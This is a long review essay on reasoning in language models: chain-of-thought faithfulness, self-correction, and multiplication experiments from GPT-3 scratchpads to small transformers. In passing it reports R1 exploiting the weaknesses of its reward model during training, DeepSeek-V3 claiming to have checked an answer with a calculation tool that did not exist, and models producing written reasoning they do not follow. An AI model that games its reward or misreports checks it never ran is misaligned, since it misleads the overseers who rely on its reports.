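In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. The models wrote out the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving a path, so a program could check every step as well as the final path. Natural-language reasoning is hard to verify line by line. The models often found a correct path after an invalid search. Models trained on shuffled data, in which each maze came with the search record of a different maze, did about as well as the first models, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement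 learning raised the share of correct paths but did not make the written searches more valid.

Phan and colleagues' results suggest the same thing, since their models often reached the right answer while leaving the planted error in the chain uncorrected. The researchers repeated the test on unpublished problems to check that the models had not memorised the answers. Kambhampati and colleagues have gone on to argue that researchers should stop describing the tokens in these chains as thoughts.

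I think the objection succeeds against evidence drawn from the wording of a chain. The number of times a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of how much it checks, and a model may write a tidy chain without following it. But the content of a chain can matter. When He and colleagues erased the running results from chains for the permutation task, accuracy fell to chance. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, though the network may not use them according to their English meaning.

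Either way, the claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning has failed, despite the objection, for trained reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, if the standard is whether final answers improve. Stechly and colleagues used that standard when they tested whether GPT-4 got more answers right by checking itself, and the tampering experiments measure final answers too. Stechly and colleagues had recommended pairing the model with a reliable checker whenever it is used. DeepSeek used one during training, and the resulting model could then do some of the checking on its own.

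The claim still describes ordinary models fairly well. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open-weight models without this kind of training and found that they solved fewer than 40% of the problems they had got wrong, even when told where the error was. Better training doesn't remove the difficulty altogether, either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do, because their remaining errors are deeper.

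### Where nothing can check the answer

Much less is known about essays, legal advice or business plans, for which no program can check whether an answer is right. Guo and colleagues could not use their method for these tasks, and instead rewarded R1 using a second model trained to predict which responses people would prefer. They found that R1 began to exploit the second model's weaknesses if training went on too long, so they used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

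Self-checking habits learned on maths might carry over to open-ended tasks, but tests on science and logic problems can't show this, because those problems also have definite answers. The little direct evidence is discouraging. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflect on their answers to an open-ended task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports that six leading models misjudged the age of a text's author, and that their explanations of these mistakes did not correct them.

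The lack of a checker also makes self-correction harder to study. To measure a recovery rate, researchers need to know when an answer has gone from wrong to right. For an essay, they have to rely on human judges, who disagree with each other, or on another language model, which may miss the same errors as the first.

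## Multiplication tests on large language models

Multiplication has none of these marking problems. Any calculator can check the answer, and an examiner can make a problem harder just by adding digits. Dziri and colleagues also relied on multiplication for much of their argument that language models match patterns instead of carrying out procedures.

### Training GPT-3 on 1.8 million products

Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues asked several models to multiply numbers of up to five digits. When the prompt contained only the question, ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. Adding a few solved questions to the prompt hardly helped. When those questions showed full working, GPT-4 did better at most sizes, but its accuracy still fell to zero on the largest.

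The models' training data might have contained too little multiplication. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on multiplication alone. They used about 1.8 million questions with answers, covering products of up to four digits by two and three digits by three, and held some back for testing. GPT-3 answered the held-back questions almost perfectly, but its accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

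The researchers next trained GPT-3 on scratchpads, which write out the intermediate steps. The scratchpad for 35 × 90 multiplies 35 by 0 and then by 9, one digit at a time. In the second multiplication, 9 × 5 = 45, so it writes 5 and carries 4, and 9 × 3 + 4 = 31, which makes the partial product 315. Shifting 315 one place left and adding the other partial product, 0, gives 3,150. An example like this takes about 250 tokens, compared with 20 for a question and answer alone, and the researchers used no training problems larger than three digits by two. GPT-3 was again almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. The result was the same when the researchers divided the problems by reasoning depth or width instead of by number of digits.

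Neural networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples, an effect called grokking. To look for it, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 for 420,000 steps on answers, which cost $50,000, and for 30,000 steps on scratchpads, which cost $40,000. Accuracy on longer numbers did not improve. They estimated that scratchpad training on all products up to five digits by five would cost about $700 million, and they invited groups with more money to take the experiments further.

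GPT-3 reads numbers in chunks of several digits, which might have caused its errors in multiplication. To test this, "Faith and Fate" also reports training GPT2-XL, a smaller and older model, from scratch with one token per digit. The 90 million training examples covered problems up to four digits by four, but the model still failed on test problems with three digits by three. It had therefore failed to learn multiplication within its training range, which is a different problem from failing to generalise to longer numbers. The next section discusses why.

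The other two tasks gave similar results. In the logic grid puzzles, a model uses clues to work out who lives in which house and other details, such as which car each person owns. GPT-3 learned puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes but failed on bigger ones. In the dynamic programming problem, a model picks numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. After training on lists of up to five numbers, GPT-3 failed on lists of six to ten.

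### Was it matching patterns?

Even when a whole answer was wrong, the models often got its first and last digits right. Dziri and colleagues had predicted this with a measure called relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is what remains of it once one knows some input digits X. A value of 1 means that X settles Y completely.

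The product of 4,217 and 3,589 must end in 3, because 7 × 9 = 63, and start with 1, because it lies between 12 million and 20 million. The last digits of two numbers always determine the last digit of their product, so their gain for that digit is 1. The first digits have a gain of 0.79 for the product's first digit, but the last digits have a gain of only 0.10 for its second-to-last digit. A model can therefore guess both ends of 15,134,813 from a few digits, but it needs nearly the whole calculation to get the middle.

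The researchers also tested whether GPT-3 was combining pieces of calculations from its training data, a process they call subgraph matching. For each value in the model's working, they counted how often the full set of steps leading to it, with the same numbers, appeared in the training data. The steps behind correct answers appeared much more often than those behind incorrect ones.

This comparison is flawed because wrong answers would have fewer matches in the training data even if the model knew the method and sometimes slipped. Under the paper's formal definition, the steps come from the model's own working, and the training data contains only correct arithmetic. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 64, neither that step nor anything built on it can match a training example. The gap may be larger than this effect explains, but the test can't show whether it is. Matching single steps also isn't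 evidence of a shortcut, since a child who learns long multiplication recalls 7 × 9 from memory too.

Dziri and colleagues' analysis of errors has a similar weakness. Almost every value was right near the start of a calculation, but the share of fully correct values fell towards zero at greater depths. Propagation errors, in which a correct calculation starts from a wrong value, were usually more common than local errors, in which the model makes a new mistake. They concluded that the models could do single steps but could not combine them. However, someone who did long multiplication correctly on paper apart from one early slip would produce the same pattern, because the slip would count as one local error and every later step that depended on it would count as a propagation error.

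Dziri and colleagues' best evidence comes from products of four digits by two, one size larger than any in the scratchpad training. When the final answer was right, the working still contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases. They suggest that the model had memorised many of these products during its original training. The figure may be slightly too high, because they counted any value missing from the reference solution as wrong, even if it belonged to another valid method. Still, it is hard to believe that the model was relying on its working when the working was wrong in about four out of five successes. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments, described in the previous section, later also found correct answers with incorrect written steps.

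Based on these results, Dziri and colleagues suggested that writing out the steps can't overcome the limits of generating one token at a time. Their experiments tested a narrower question, whether a model that imitates short scratchpads can write longer ones.

### Longer numbers

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, tested newer models in 2024 on multiplication problems with increasing numbers of digits. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), he reported that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers, while o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. He later found that o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, began to struggle at about 13 digits.

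Deng still considered o1's result a major flaw. He told the University of Waterloo that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily extend the method to ten digits, whereas a language model trained on numbers of up to nine digits typically can't.

A model that knows long multiplication can still become less accurate as numbers get longer, because it has more chances to slip. If it gets half of all nine-digit products right, slips alone would lower its accuracy to about 42% at ten digits and 3% at twenty, since two nine-digit numbers require 81 single-digit multiplications and two ten-digit numbers require 100. A model that had learned only certain lengths would do well up to some length and then fail abruptly, as GPT-3 did. The shape of the accuracy curve is therefore better evidence of whether a model knows the method than the length at which it starts to struggle.

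The multiplication method also affects how many steps are needed and what kinds of errors occur. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes several methods, including long multiplication, splitting a number into simpler parts, and rounding a number and then correcting the result. In an online comment, *The simplest task I've found that breaks every LLM is*, a user reported that o1 could usually multiply five-digit numbers but not six-digit ones when told to use the school method and show every carry. The user had tried only a few examples, but suspected that prescribing the method had made the task harder.

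In *LLM Mental Math*, the GitHub user sanand0 (2025) asked 67 models to calculate seven products, ranging from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers. To simplify one calculation, o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766. DeepSeek-V3's response described checking the answer with a calculation tool that did not exist. In a June 2026 update, which gave models five attempts at each product, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30.

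sanand0 describes a major improvement since May 2025, when no model had solved the nine-digit problem. But the marking program had rounded the correct answer to that problem. The correct answer is an odd number too large for the program's number format to store exactly, so the program would have marked it wrong. The problem was also 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which is such a tidy pair of numbers that the product may well be in the training data. The test is only weak evidence that the newest models can handle nine digits reliably.

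### The same model with and without working

The most useful comparison keeps the model the same and changes how much it may write. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models from 2025 on 500 multiplication problems. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and many had decimal places. They counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

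| Model | Accuracy with little or no reasoning | Accuracy with maximal reasoning | Tokens per problem with maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT OSS 120B | not tested | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 wrote an average of 21 tokens, little more than the answer. It therefore needed to write out intermediate steps to solve almost all the problems that it got right with maximal reasoning.

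Models earned the scores in the first column mostly on short numbers. Kreitner and colleagues drew the total number of digits in each problem uniformly from 2 to 34, so about 15% of problems had six digits or fewer. This fits *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), where most models multiplied three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time without written reasoning, but even leading models could not multiply five-digit numbers. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right when answering directly, and since then the numbers that models can multiply this way have grown by only a digit or so.

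GPT-5's 97.8% is an average over easy and hard problems, but its accuracy was also high on the longest numbers. About a fifth of the problems had at least 28 digits in total, and even if all of GPT-5's mistakes were in that group, it would have got about nine in ten of those problems right. The marking was lenient on these problems, since their exact products can have around 30 digits and only the first 15 had to be right.

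*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports less favourable results. Leading models stayed above 50% up to eight digits, smaller models collapsed at four, and every model failed at 15. The difference in marking may explain part of the conflict, as may the choice of models and how long they could reason. Even among models reasoning at full length, Kreitner and colleagues' results range from 28% to 98%.

### Could a calculator explain it?

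A company can connect its model to a calculator or let it run code, and users may not be able to tell. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators and saw no sign of calculator use in the reasoning they could read. The models' frequent mistakes also suggest that they worked unaided. But the researchers could not see everything that proprietary systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini do before answering, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.

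Hidden tools are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because anyone can run the open-weight models GPT OSS 120B, Qwen3 and DeepSeek v3.1 without a calculator. GPT OSS got 87.2% right, and reasoning more than tripled the accuracy of the other two. Written working still makes a very large difference when GPT-5 is excluded.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. The version that could run code usually wrote a short Python program and did far better. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly. Its score therefore measures whether the model uses the tool when needed and copies the output correctly, so it isn't evidence about reasoning depth.

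### The cost of an answer

Kreitner and colleagues report that reasoning models use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation. GPT OSS used fewer, but GPT-5 used 8,749 for an average multiplication, 16,165 for a division and 28,086 for a power or root.

The token use for multiplication is less wasteful than it sounds. Dziri and colleagues' scratchpads needed about 40 tokens for each single-digit multiplication. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers requires 225 of these, so the same format would take about 9,000 tokens. Most of the problems were shorter, though, and GPT OSS needed only about a fifth as many tokens as GPT-5. Writing more didn't guarantee better answers either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most and had the lowest accuracy of the models that reasoned.

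The number of tokens used matters when multiplication is only one step in a larger problem. Thirty products at GPT-5's average would fill a context window of 256,000 tokens. Developers could relax this token limit by shortening the working or by teaching models to do more in each pass. Kreitner and colleagues favour the second approach and propose giving the network each number as a single token made up of its binary digits. A six-layer model they trained this way got 97.8% of products right without written steps, the same as GPT-5 with thousands of tokens.

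### What still goes wrong

Long multiplication ends with an addition, and models also make mistakes when adding long numbers. Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which normally reason before they answer.

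Two kinds of mistakes accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One was misalignment, in which the model added digits from the wrong columns. For 555,555 + 123,456, a model that shifts the first number by one place starts writing 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted by three places, probably because of how they split numbers into tokens. This may also explain why some models were better at certain long additions than at shorter ones.

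The other kind is a close carry error, which happens when a column adds up to 9 or 10. In 38 + 51, the units add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 89. A model that carries anyway writes 9 as the first digit. Models write answers from left to right, so unless they have worked out the sum beforehand, they have to predict carries from columns they haven't reached yet.

Close carry errors were largely independent, so LeCun's formula describes them well if it counts close carries instead of tokens. About 19% of columns in a random addition are close, so a 100-digit problem has around 19 close columns. A model that gets 1% of close carries wrong would avoid these errors in about 83% of such problems. The formula doesn't cover misalignment.

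In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day looked for similar patterns in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, up to three digits by four digits, without letting them write out their working. The best model got 61% right, and the worst got 25%.

In one of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7% of wrong digits in the tens column were off by an even number, compared with about 44% for random guesses. If the correct digit was 4, for example, the model was far more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. The average wrong answer was about 1% away from the true product.

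These errors suggest that the model can estimate the size of the answer well and identify whether a digit is odd or even, but often can't determine the exact digit. Dziri and colleagues found similar partial knowledge in 2023. However, the pattern in the tens column was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it doesn't hold for language models in general. The experiment also provides no evidence about reasoning models, which can write out the partial products.

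### What is left of the 2023 conclusion

The claim that written steps can't solve the problem is wrong for trained reasoning models. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.2% to 97.8% when it could write out its working, and DeepSeek v3.1's rose from 20.2% to 63.6%. Memorised answers can't explain these gains, because there are about 8 × 10²⁹ ways to choose two 15-digit numbers. The models must be combining smaller calculations correctly through long chains of steps.

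Dziri and colleagues noted as a limitation of their study that other ways of writing out the reasoning might work better. GPT-3 had learned to copy one format from short examples, while a reasoning model rewarded for correct final answers can use any method.

None of the later tests shows that a model can learn multiplication on short numbers and then apply it to numbers of any length. Deng pointed out that companies such as OpenAI don't fully disclose their training data, so GPT-5 may have practised on products with 15 digits or more. If so, Kreitner and colleagues' problems were within its training range, and its success wouldn't contradict what Dziri and colleagues found when they tested GPT-3 outside its range. To settle this, someone would have to train a reasoning model on products up to a known length, keep all longer products out of its data, and then test it on numbers several times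 as long.

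## Small transformers trained to multiply

Dziri and colleagues' GPT2-XL failed at multiplication even within its training range. Either no setting of the network's weights could do the calculation without writing out the steps, or one could and training didn't find it. A task is expressible if some setting of the weights solves it, and learnable if training finds such a setting from a practical amount of data. The theorems about a single forward pass don't rule out multiplication, but they don't show that a particular network can express it, let alone learn it. To find out, researchers have trained small transformers to multiply and examined how the successful ones work.

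### The column formula

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write long multiplication as one formula per column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that in 4,217 the digit a₀ is 7 and a₃ is 4. The running sum for column k is

t_k = (the sum of all products a_i b_j with i + j = k) + r_(k−1),

where r_(k−1) is the carry from the column to the right. The last digit of t_k goes into the answer, and the rest of t_k is the next carry. For 4,217 × 3,589:

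| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×9 = 63 | 0 | 63 | 3 |
| 1 | 1×9 + 7×8 = 65 | 6 | 71 | 1 |
| 2 | 2×9 + 1×8 + 7×5 = 61 | 7 | 68 | 8 |
| 3 | 4×9 + 2×8 + 1×5 + 7×3 = 78 | 6 | 84 | 4 |
| 4 | 4×8 + 2×5 + 1×3 = 45 | 8 | 53 | 3 |
| 5 | 4×5 + 2×3 = 26 | 5 | 31 | 1 |
| 6 | 4×3 = 12 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 7 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 15,134,813.

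The middle digits of a product are the hardest because they depend on both the first and last digits of the numbers being multiplied. For example, 4,217 × 3,589 is 15,134,813. Changing the last digit of 4,217 from 7 to 8 makes the product 15,138,402, which has the same first four digits. Changing the first digit from 4 to 5 instead makes it 18,723,813, which has the same last three digits. The thousands digit changes in both cases, from 4 to 8 and from 4 to 3.

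The same pattern appears when larger models learn to multiply. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Both models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. They conclude that language models learn shortcuts instead of the algorithm. But their largest training set had only 64,800 examples, so the experiment is better evidence of what models learn first than of what they can learn.

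### Taking the written steps away

Implicit chain-of-thought training uses written reasoning steps to teach a model to answer without writing them. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, first did this with three networks. The first learned to write out the steps, the second learned to produce the answer from the first network's internal activity, and the third learned to predict that activity from the question alone. Joined together, the second and third networks could answer directly. This method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, an old and small OpenAI model, from 2% to 96% on products of two five-digit numbers.

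Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, describe a simpler method that needs only one network. The model first learns to write out all the steps. The researchers then delete these steps from its training examples a little at a time, starting at the beginning, and continue training after each deletion. They write all numbers backwards, so 12 × 34 becomes 2 1 × 4 3, and the partial products 48 and 360 become 8 4 and 0 6 3.

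| Stage | What the model learns to write after the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| … | … |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

By the last stage, the model writes only the answer, 408, with its digits reversed. It can still read the answer digits it has already written, but it has no written partial products or carries.

The method greatly improved the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters:

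| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out the 246 tokens of intermediate steps. GPT-2 Small could therefore express nine-digit multiplication, although ordinary training failed to teach it even four-digit multiplication reliably. The method failed at eleven digits, where accuracy fell to zero once all the steps were removed. With only some of the steps removed, the model still got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as with all of them.

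### Inside a two-layer model

Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn four-digit multiplication this way, so that they could study how it worked. Two layers with four attention heads each were enough. They trained this network from scratch on 80,800 products, and it got all 1,000 test problems right.

The same network got only about 1% of answers right when Bai and colleagues trained it on questions and answers alone. It did no better on its own training examples, so it hadn't memorised them. It got about 81% of individual digits right, meaning a typical answer had one or two wrong digits. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers did just as badly.

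In the successful network, the first layer pairs up digits. At each position after the start of the second number, an attention head attends mainly to one digit from each factor and stores a combination of the two there. When the model is about to write an answer digit, the second layer retrieves the pairs needed to compute that digit.

To compute the hundreds digit of 4,217 × 3,589, the model needs the three products in column 2 and the earlier products that determine the carry. The first layer stores 2×9 at the position of the 9, and both 1×8 and 7×5 at the position of the 5. It stores 1×9 and 7×8 at the position of the first answer digit, which the model has already written. Bai and colleagues are less sure how the model retrieves the remaining product, 7×9. This arrangement resembles the shallow circuit for multiplication, which also forms all the products at once and then adds them.

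A linear formula could also recover the running sum much more accurately from the successful network's internal activity than from the failed network's. In the failed network, changing an early digit of the input did not affect the middle digits of the answer as it should. The successful network represented the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one face and the odd digits on the other, while the failed network's digits had no obvious arrangement.

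### Why ordinary training gets stuck

During ordinary training, the network quickly learned columns 0, 1 and 7, and later column 2. It never learned columns 3 to 6, even after they became the only remaining source of error. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a model already has the right carry for column 3 and has correctly computed some of the four products in that column. If the unknown digits are random, its best guess at the answer digit is right about 11% of the time with none of the products, 12% with one, 14.5% with two, 27% with three and 100% with all four. Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves a network through many small changes, but here the first few correct products barely reduce the error.

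Written steps avoid this problem because the model has to predict each partial product and gets separate feedback on each one. The steps still have to be small enough to learn. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that models with about 10.6 million parameters reliably learned to write the partial products but failed when they had to sum as many as nine of them at once.

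To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues gave the two-layer network feedback on the running sum without any written steps. They attached a small linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained the whole network to minimise

ordinary prediction error + λ × average of (predicted t_k − true t_k)²,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Accuracy rose to 99%. The squared error gives credit for partial progress, which the answer digit does not. In column 3 of the example, where the running sum is 84, an estimate of 70 is better than one of 50, so each extra product that the network includes tends to help.

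This repair shows that two layers are enough without a written chain at any stage of training. But the trainer still has to specify which intermediate result the network should calculate, so the repair works only when the trainer already knows a good method. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it is specific to multiplication.

### Repairs that don't give away the method

Networks can also learn to multiply without being told any intermediate results. *Seq-VCR* (2024), by Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues including LeCun, attributed the failures to representation collapse, in which the lists of numbers that stand for different tokens become too similar. The team found this collapse in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small. They added a training penalty for numbers that varied too little between examples or that rose and fell together. They also put two meaningless "pause" tokens between the question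 and the answer, which gave the network extra positions to calculate at but no extra layers.

| Training of GPT-2 Small | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens only | 28% | 0% |
| Penalty only | 52% | 0% |
| Both | 99.2% | 99.5% |

Neither change contains any information about carries or partial products, so gradient descent must have found a method by itself. It is less clear whether collapse was the original cause. The repair is also narrow, raising accuracy on grade-school word problems only from 19.1% to 20.2%, while training with written steps reached 43.7%.

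Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, improved accuracy by changing only the format. They trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of numbers with up to four digits. With a space between neighbouring digits, three training runs reached 78%, 80% and 89%, while a single run without spaces reached 1%. They suggest that a space gives the network a free position at which to work out the next digit. They haven't ruled out the simpler possibility that more positions allow more computation.

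The network did store the carries at the spaces. Satariyan and colleagues replaced its internal state at the space before the thousands digit with the state from a problem with a different carry. The digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. Most of the network's remaining mistakes were off by one, as would happen if it estimated a carry slightly wrong.

Ordinary training can also work. MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, gets 80% of four-digit products right without written steps at 100 million parameters, 90% at 500 million and 95% at 2 billion, according to figures Deng and colleagues compiled. Bai and colleagues' finding that a larger network doesn't help therefore applies to their set-up, with 80,800 examples and at most 12 layers.

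### A grid instead of a line

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication seems hard only because of how transformers receive and process the digits. In a line of text, the digits that contribute to one digit of the answer can be far apart. Wei instead multiplies each pair of digits from two binary numbers and places the products on a grid, with a_i b_j in row i and column j. At each step, every product moves one row down and one column to the left, so all products with the same i + j end up in the same cell of the first column. Cells in that column also pass carries to the cell below, so each change depends only on neighbouring cells.

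A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length, without an error in any test.

Wei tested only 50 pairs of numbers at each length above 16 bits, but there is good reason to believe the result. Under this rule, a cell in the first column keeps at most 1, receives at most 1 from the diagonal and gets a carry of at most 1, so it never holds more than 3. Long numbers therefore produce much the same local patterns as short ones, and the network only has to get those patterns right. It also rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which removes small errors before they build up.

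But the result is weak evidence of what a transformer can do in a fixed number of layers. The grid already contains every partial product at the start, and the training data gave the correct next state for each step. The network also has to run once per step, 4,106 times for the longest numbers, which makes it more like a model that writes out its working. Wei tested only binary numbers, and decimal carries are more complicated.

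The layout can't be the whole explanation for the transformers' failures. Wei gave small transformers the same grid, and they learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to repeat the step many times. GPT-2 Small learned nine-digit multiplication with the digits written in a line. Wei's argument explains why transformers fail on numbers longer than those in training more convincingly than it explains why they get stuck on four-digit numbers.

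### When worked examples are rare

The text used to train language models probably contains many bare answers and fewer worked solutions. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training GPT-2 models from scratch on 808,000 multiplication problems, only some with full working.

When 10% or 25% of the training examples included working, accuracy stayed near zero when the model always chose its most likely next token. Yet in some runs the model had learned to multiply. If it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it wrote out the working about as often as its training data did, and then got the answer right. When it left out the working, it guessed. Since a bare answer was more likely than a worked one, always choosing the most likely token made it guess every time.

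Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on five-digit products to about 100%. If the model writes out the working in 250 of 1,000 attempts and gets those right, the other 750 are guesses at a ten-digit number, and almost all of them are wrong. Rewarding correct answers therefore in effect rewards writing out the working, and the model soon does so every time.

The model had learned how to multiply from the worked examples, and reinforcement learning taught it to use that method. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and working shown in 10% of examples, none of the three models learned from the working, so reinforcement learning had no method to reinforce. The experiment shows that a model's measured accuracy can jump from almost zero to almost perfect without the model getting much better at the individual steps. This may partly explain why reasoning models improved so quickly,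 but commercial training data is far messier than these examples.

### What small models can and can't show

Transformers can also fail to learn tasks other than multiplication that they are able to express. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories about a single forward pass with experiments. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. A prediction that a task is easy often relies on hand-designed weights, which training may never find. For example, parity is in TC0, but the small transformers in these experiments couldn't fit even their training examples.

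Altabaa and colleagues also warn that a theory can correctly predict a failure for the wrong reason. Peng and colleagues' explanation of the multiplication failures has this problem. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (Baliga and Kim, 2026) extended Amiri and colleagues' lower bound for multiplication to attention heads that each retrieve a fixed number of tokens, but GPT-2's heads are not restricted in this way.

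For numbers of up to nine digits, the ceiling came from how the models were trained. GPT2-XL probably got stuck in the same way as the smaller networks, although these experiments didn't examine it. The experiments also don't show whether any transformer can learn a method that works at every length, since researchers trained and tested the successful ones on numbers of the same size.

Claims about commercial models need separate evidence. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, an article about Bai and colleagues' work, says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. That isn't true of models that can write out their working, since GPT-5 scored 97.8% on much longer numbers. The article also says that models get stuck without "an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information", but the network that succeeded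 and the one that failed had the same architecture.

A large model may not multiply the way these small ones do. It learns arithmetic from mixed text, often reads several digits as one token, and can write out its steps. Satariyan and colleagues cite studies that found large pretrained models using rules of thumb for different ranges of numbers instead of a mechanism for carrying. Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-5's internals to see which description fits, but they could examine an open-weight model such as GPT OSS 120B.

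## How far models get without writing steps down

The small networks in the previous section were trained specifically to do one task in a single pass. Commercial models learn from mixed text, so researchers test how much they can do before their first token by asking them questions and forbidding written working. These tests probe the forward-pass limit, the ceiling that theory predicts most firmly. Unless TC0 and NC1 are equal, some chains of dependent steps are too long for any fixed number of layers. But the proof doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail, which for a network with a hundred layers could be two steps or many thousands.

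### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of several sizes questions that require two lookups, or hops. For example, to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then his spouse as Yoko Ono. Press's team defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both single-hop questions correctly. Larger models improved faster on single facts than on combining them, so the gap did not shrink with size, as *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) recounts.

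In newer models the gap shrinks with size, but not steadily. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter one, but the 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. Reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, had smaller gaps. DeepSeek's R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

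A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without making both hops. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which translates a network's internal state at a middle layer into the words it most resembles. When a 3-billion-parameter model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers first. But the director's name never appeared when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, so it seems to have gone straight from the film to the year.

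### Facts that never appeared together

One shortcut is to remember the answer from a text that mentions both ends of the chain. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) removed questions for which this was likely. On the remaining questions, when GPT-4o knew the individual facts, it combined them correctly only 7.6% of the time without written steps and 92.8% of the time with them. The paper also found that the best models succeeded 80% of the time when the intermediate fact was a country and 5% when it was a year.

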